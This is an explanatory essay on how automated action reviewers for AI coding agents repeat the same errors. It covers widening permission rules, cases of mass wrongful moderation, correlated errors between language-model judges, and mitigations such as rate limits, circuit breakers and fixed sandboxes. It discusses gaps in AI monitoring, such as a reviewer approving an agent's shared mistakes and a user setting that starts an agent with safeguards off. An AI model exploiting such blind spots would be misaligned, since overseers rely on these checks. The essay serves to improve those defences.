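In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a programming language such as Python. This is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

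OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with safeguards switched off.

At the pace Anthropic reported, every command-line user would have such a rule within about a year, though growth will presumably slow before then. The figure counts users rather than actions, so it doesn't show how many commands skip approval or how many of those do harm.

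Auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules until the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules stay in force, and even a sensible one can become dangerous. For example, if a user allows an agent to run a project's cleanup script, that permission still applies after somebody edits the script to delete more.

Because these commands skip review, the reviewer's error rates won't reveal this kind of drift. Developers should track the share of actions that run under users' exceptions. They could also make each exception expire after a few months unless the user renews it, and cancel it sooner if the script it covers changes.

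## One error repeated many times

Drift usually builds up over months, but a single wrong rule can cause thousands of mistakes in an afternoon because software applies it to every matching case.

If a thousand moderators each review one copy of a borderline picture, some will remove it and others will leave it up. Their mistakes affect only some of the people who posted it, and their disagreement shows that the case is hard. A single rule or classifier treats every copy nearly the same way, so it is right almost every time or wrong almost every time. People make shared mistakes too, for instance when they all follow a badly written rule, but their errors are usually more scattered.

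### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers with batons beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank of banned material about criminal organizations. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake.

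Meta's software removed other copies too. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The user in the Board's case lost their appeal because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

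Overturn rates are usually a poor guide to error rates, but every appeal here concerned the same image, so the 98% was strong evidence that the bank entry was wrong. The 215 appeals don't show how many posts Meta removed. Meta calculated the total but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

Two safeguards should have prevented this. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, so either that check failed or both reviewers made the same mistake. The successful appeals also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the cartoon was still in the bank when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta restored the remaining posts and canceled the penalties that came with the removals only after the Board raised the case.

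### "Memphis"

On 14 March 2021, Twitter began locking people's accounts for 12 hours if they posted the word "Memphis". Many of them had been writing about the footballer Memphis Depay. Twitter accused them of posting someone's personal information, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Suspends Users Who Tweet The Word 'Memphis'*. The problem lasted several hours, during which users tricked each other into posting the word.

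Fixing the rule did not immediately undo its effects. Gizmodo's *Twitter Banned Me for Saying the 'M' Word* (2021) reports that its writer was still locked out after Twitter announced that it had fixed the bug. Twitter said the next day that it had reinstated the affected accounts, but it never explained the cause. One security specialist guessed that an employee had tried to block a street address and the system had kept only the city.

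Social Media Today reported a similar failure in June 2025, when Facebook suspended many harmless groups at once, including groups for Pokémon and mechanical keyboards, and blamed a technical error. Deliberately changing settings can have the same effect. Early in the war in Gaza, Meta temporarily lowered its classifiers' removal thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Oversight Board found that this led to "drastic removal" of permitted posts.

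### What an average hides

Suppose two action reviewers each judge 100,000 actions, 1,000 from each of 100 customers, and each reviewer is wrong on 1% of them. The first reviewer's mistakes are unrelated. The second repeats the same mistake, approving a cleanup command in a particular tool without recognising that the command also deletes backups. Ten customers use that tool, and each runs the command 100 times.

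| | Scattered errors | One repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors per customer | about 10 for everyone | 100 for ten customers, none for the other 90 |
| Errors found in a test of 1,000 different cases | about 10 | usually none |
| Error rate if 50 customers use the tool | still about 1% | 5% |

The test finds nothing because it includes each case only once. The second reviewer's 100,000 actions contain about 99,000 different cases, only one of which is faulty, so a test of 1,000 different cases has about a 1% chance of including it. A random sample of 1,000 actions with the duplicates left in would contain about ten copies of the faulty case. Developers often have good reasons to remove duplicates from test data, but they should also keep a version in which common actions appear as often as they do in real use.

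The last row is the most troubling because the reviewer's error rate has risen fivefold when more customers adopted a tool, even though the reviewer itself hasn't changed. One advantage of a repeated error is that correcting a single rule can fix all 1,000 decisions.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Before Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2026, Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about his opponent. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate. Even a translation system that made very few errors could mislead voters if they kept helping the same candidate.

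### Agents and reviewers with the same blind spots

An action reviewer repeats its mistakes across a great many sessions because they share one model and one set of default rules. Anthropic offers auto mode through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a company that moves from one cloud to another doesn't get an independent reviewer.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. When auto mode launched, its reviewer appears to have been Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as the agent, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's action reviewer is likewise a second Codex agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a related system that checks finished code, in which the writer and the reviewer were part of the same Codex model.

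An agent usually proposes an action because it has judged the action acceptable. If the reviewer has learned to judge actions in similar ways, it will tend to approve the agent's mistakes. It may still do well on synthetic attacks that the agent would never have attempted.

#### Measurements between models

Studies of other tasks show that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have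 given the same answer.

People's errors seem to be less alike than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. The comparison is therefore rough, but the gap is large.

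Newer models haven't solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the researchers' formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide as much independent evidence as

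n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Some apparently shared errors may come from bad labels. If a label is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists disagreement among human raters as one possible reason that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a small, fast model of the kind Beno tested on agent actions.

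#### How much a second reviewer helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When two reviewers each miss 17 of 100 harmful actions and their errors are independent, the second catches about 14 of the 17 that the first misses, as in the earlier audit example. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 11 of the 100, so the second would catch only about six of the 17. The 0.56 comes from judging chatbot answers, and the correlation for agent actions could be quite different.

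Choosing a reviewer from another model family may help less than developers hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models by reading their internal activity to see whether they accepted false claims. With one method of reading it, the error correlation was 0.26 for different-family pairs and 0.36 for same-family pairs. But the two models in different-family pairs still both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

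Making a second reviewer more accurate can help more than making its errors less like the first's. Suppose two reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will miss the same action about 8.0% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 6.6%, while halving the second reviewer's miss rate instead lowers it to 5.2%.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reached a similar result by planting 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. A review by a cheaper model from a third company was no better than a same-model review.

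A second supplier is still worth considering for the most dangerous actions, but it adds cost and delay, and the developer has to send another company the user's conversation, which may contain private code. Asking the same model several times is cheaper but adds little protection because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, copies of one model can vote for the same wrong answer.

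### Limiting the damage

#### Gradual release

A developer can apply a new reviewer or rule to 1% of sessions first. Suppose there are a million sessions a day. An error that affects one session in 1,000 would appear about ten times on the first day of the trial, instead of about 1,000 times under a full release. But an error that affects one session in a million would appear in the trial only about once every 100 days. Gradual release therefore catches only common mistakes. It also delays improvements, so a fix for a dangerous gap may justify a faster release.

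#### Limits on similar actions

The refusal limits in Claude Code and Codex count refusals within one session or one request, so they can't detect a harmful action that the reviewer keeps approving, or one that occurs once in each of 1,000 sessions.

A developer could also limit how many similar actions the automated reviewer can approve. For example, after 20 deletions of the same kind in a session, the agent would have to ask the user before continuing. A second limit could count similar deletions across all of a company's sessions. Legitimate bulk jobs would hit these limits too, so users would need a way to approve a whole job in advance. Counting across companies would reveal problems sooner, but the developer would have to collect more information about its customers' work.

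#### Alarms that lead to action

Each rule should have its own alarm. If one rule normally blocks 20 actions a day and suddenly blocks 400, the change is obvious in that rule's count but could go unnoticed in a total of several thousand blocks. The drawback is more false alarms. With 40 rules, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, staff would have to investigate one about every two and a half days.

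A sudden rise in wrongful approvals is harder to notice because reviewers approve nearly everything. Counting approved deletions or permission changes by type would help, but an increase might only mean that users have started a new project.

The cartoon case shows that an alarm does little if nobody has to respond. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a stronger design that some of its teams had adopted, an "appeals circuit breaker". The circuit breaker pauses enforcement against a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable, and the pause lasts until somebody reviews the cluster again. If a circuit breaker had paused the cartoon's entry after ten successful appeals, the other 200 might not have been necessary.

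While a rule is paused, some harmful items may get through, and people who dislike the rule may try to trigger a pause on purpose. For agents, it is safer to send the affected actions to the user for approval than to allow them. Similarly, when somebody confirms that the reviewer approved a harmful action, the system could require the user's approval for similar actions until the developer has fixed the cause.

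#### Withdrawing a rule and reversing its effects

Someone must have the authority to withdraw a faulty rule at any hour, without waiting for the next software release. A hasty withdrawal could also cause thousands of mistakes, so the developer should first test the change on a small set of known harmful actions.

The developer then has to find the decisions the rule has already affected. This is fairly simple for a wrongly banned image, because the platform can search for every match, restore the posts and cancel the strikes. Meta also moves wrongly banked images to "ignore" banks so that its software won't remove them again. But it declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they could be misleading without context.

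Agents' actions are harder to match, because whether a command was acceptable depends on the session. A developer can search its logs for decisions that used the faulty rule, but people or another model must then check each session. If the rule wrongly approved an action, the developer also has to tell the people affected while backups still exist. This work requires detailed logs, which cost money to store and create privacy risks.

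#### Fixed technical limits

Limits that don't depend on a model's judgement are the best protection against errors that the agent and reviewer share. OpenAI, for example, requires its own staff to use the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, use auto mode but forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings. Claude Code applies these settings first, so a mistake by the reviewer can't override them.

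These limits are imprecise. A ban on recursive deletes also blocks some ordinary cleanup, and an agent may be able to delete the same files with a different command. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A faulty configuration copied to every machine will also repeat the same error on all of them, so a company should test the limits by attempting a few forbidden actions in a copy of the system.
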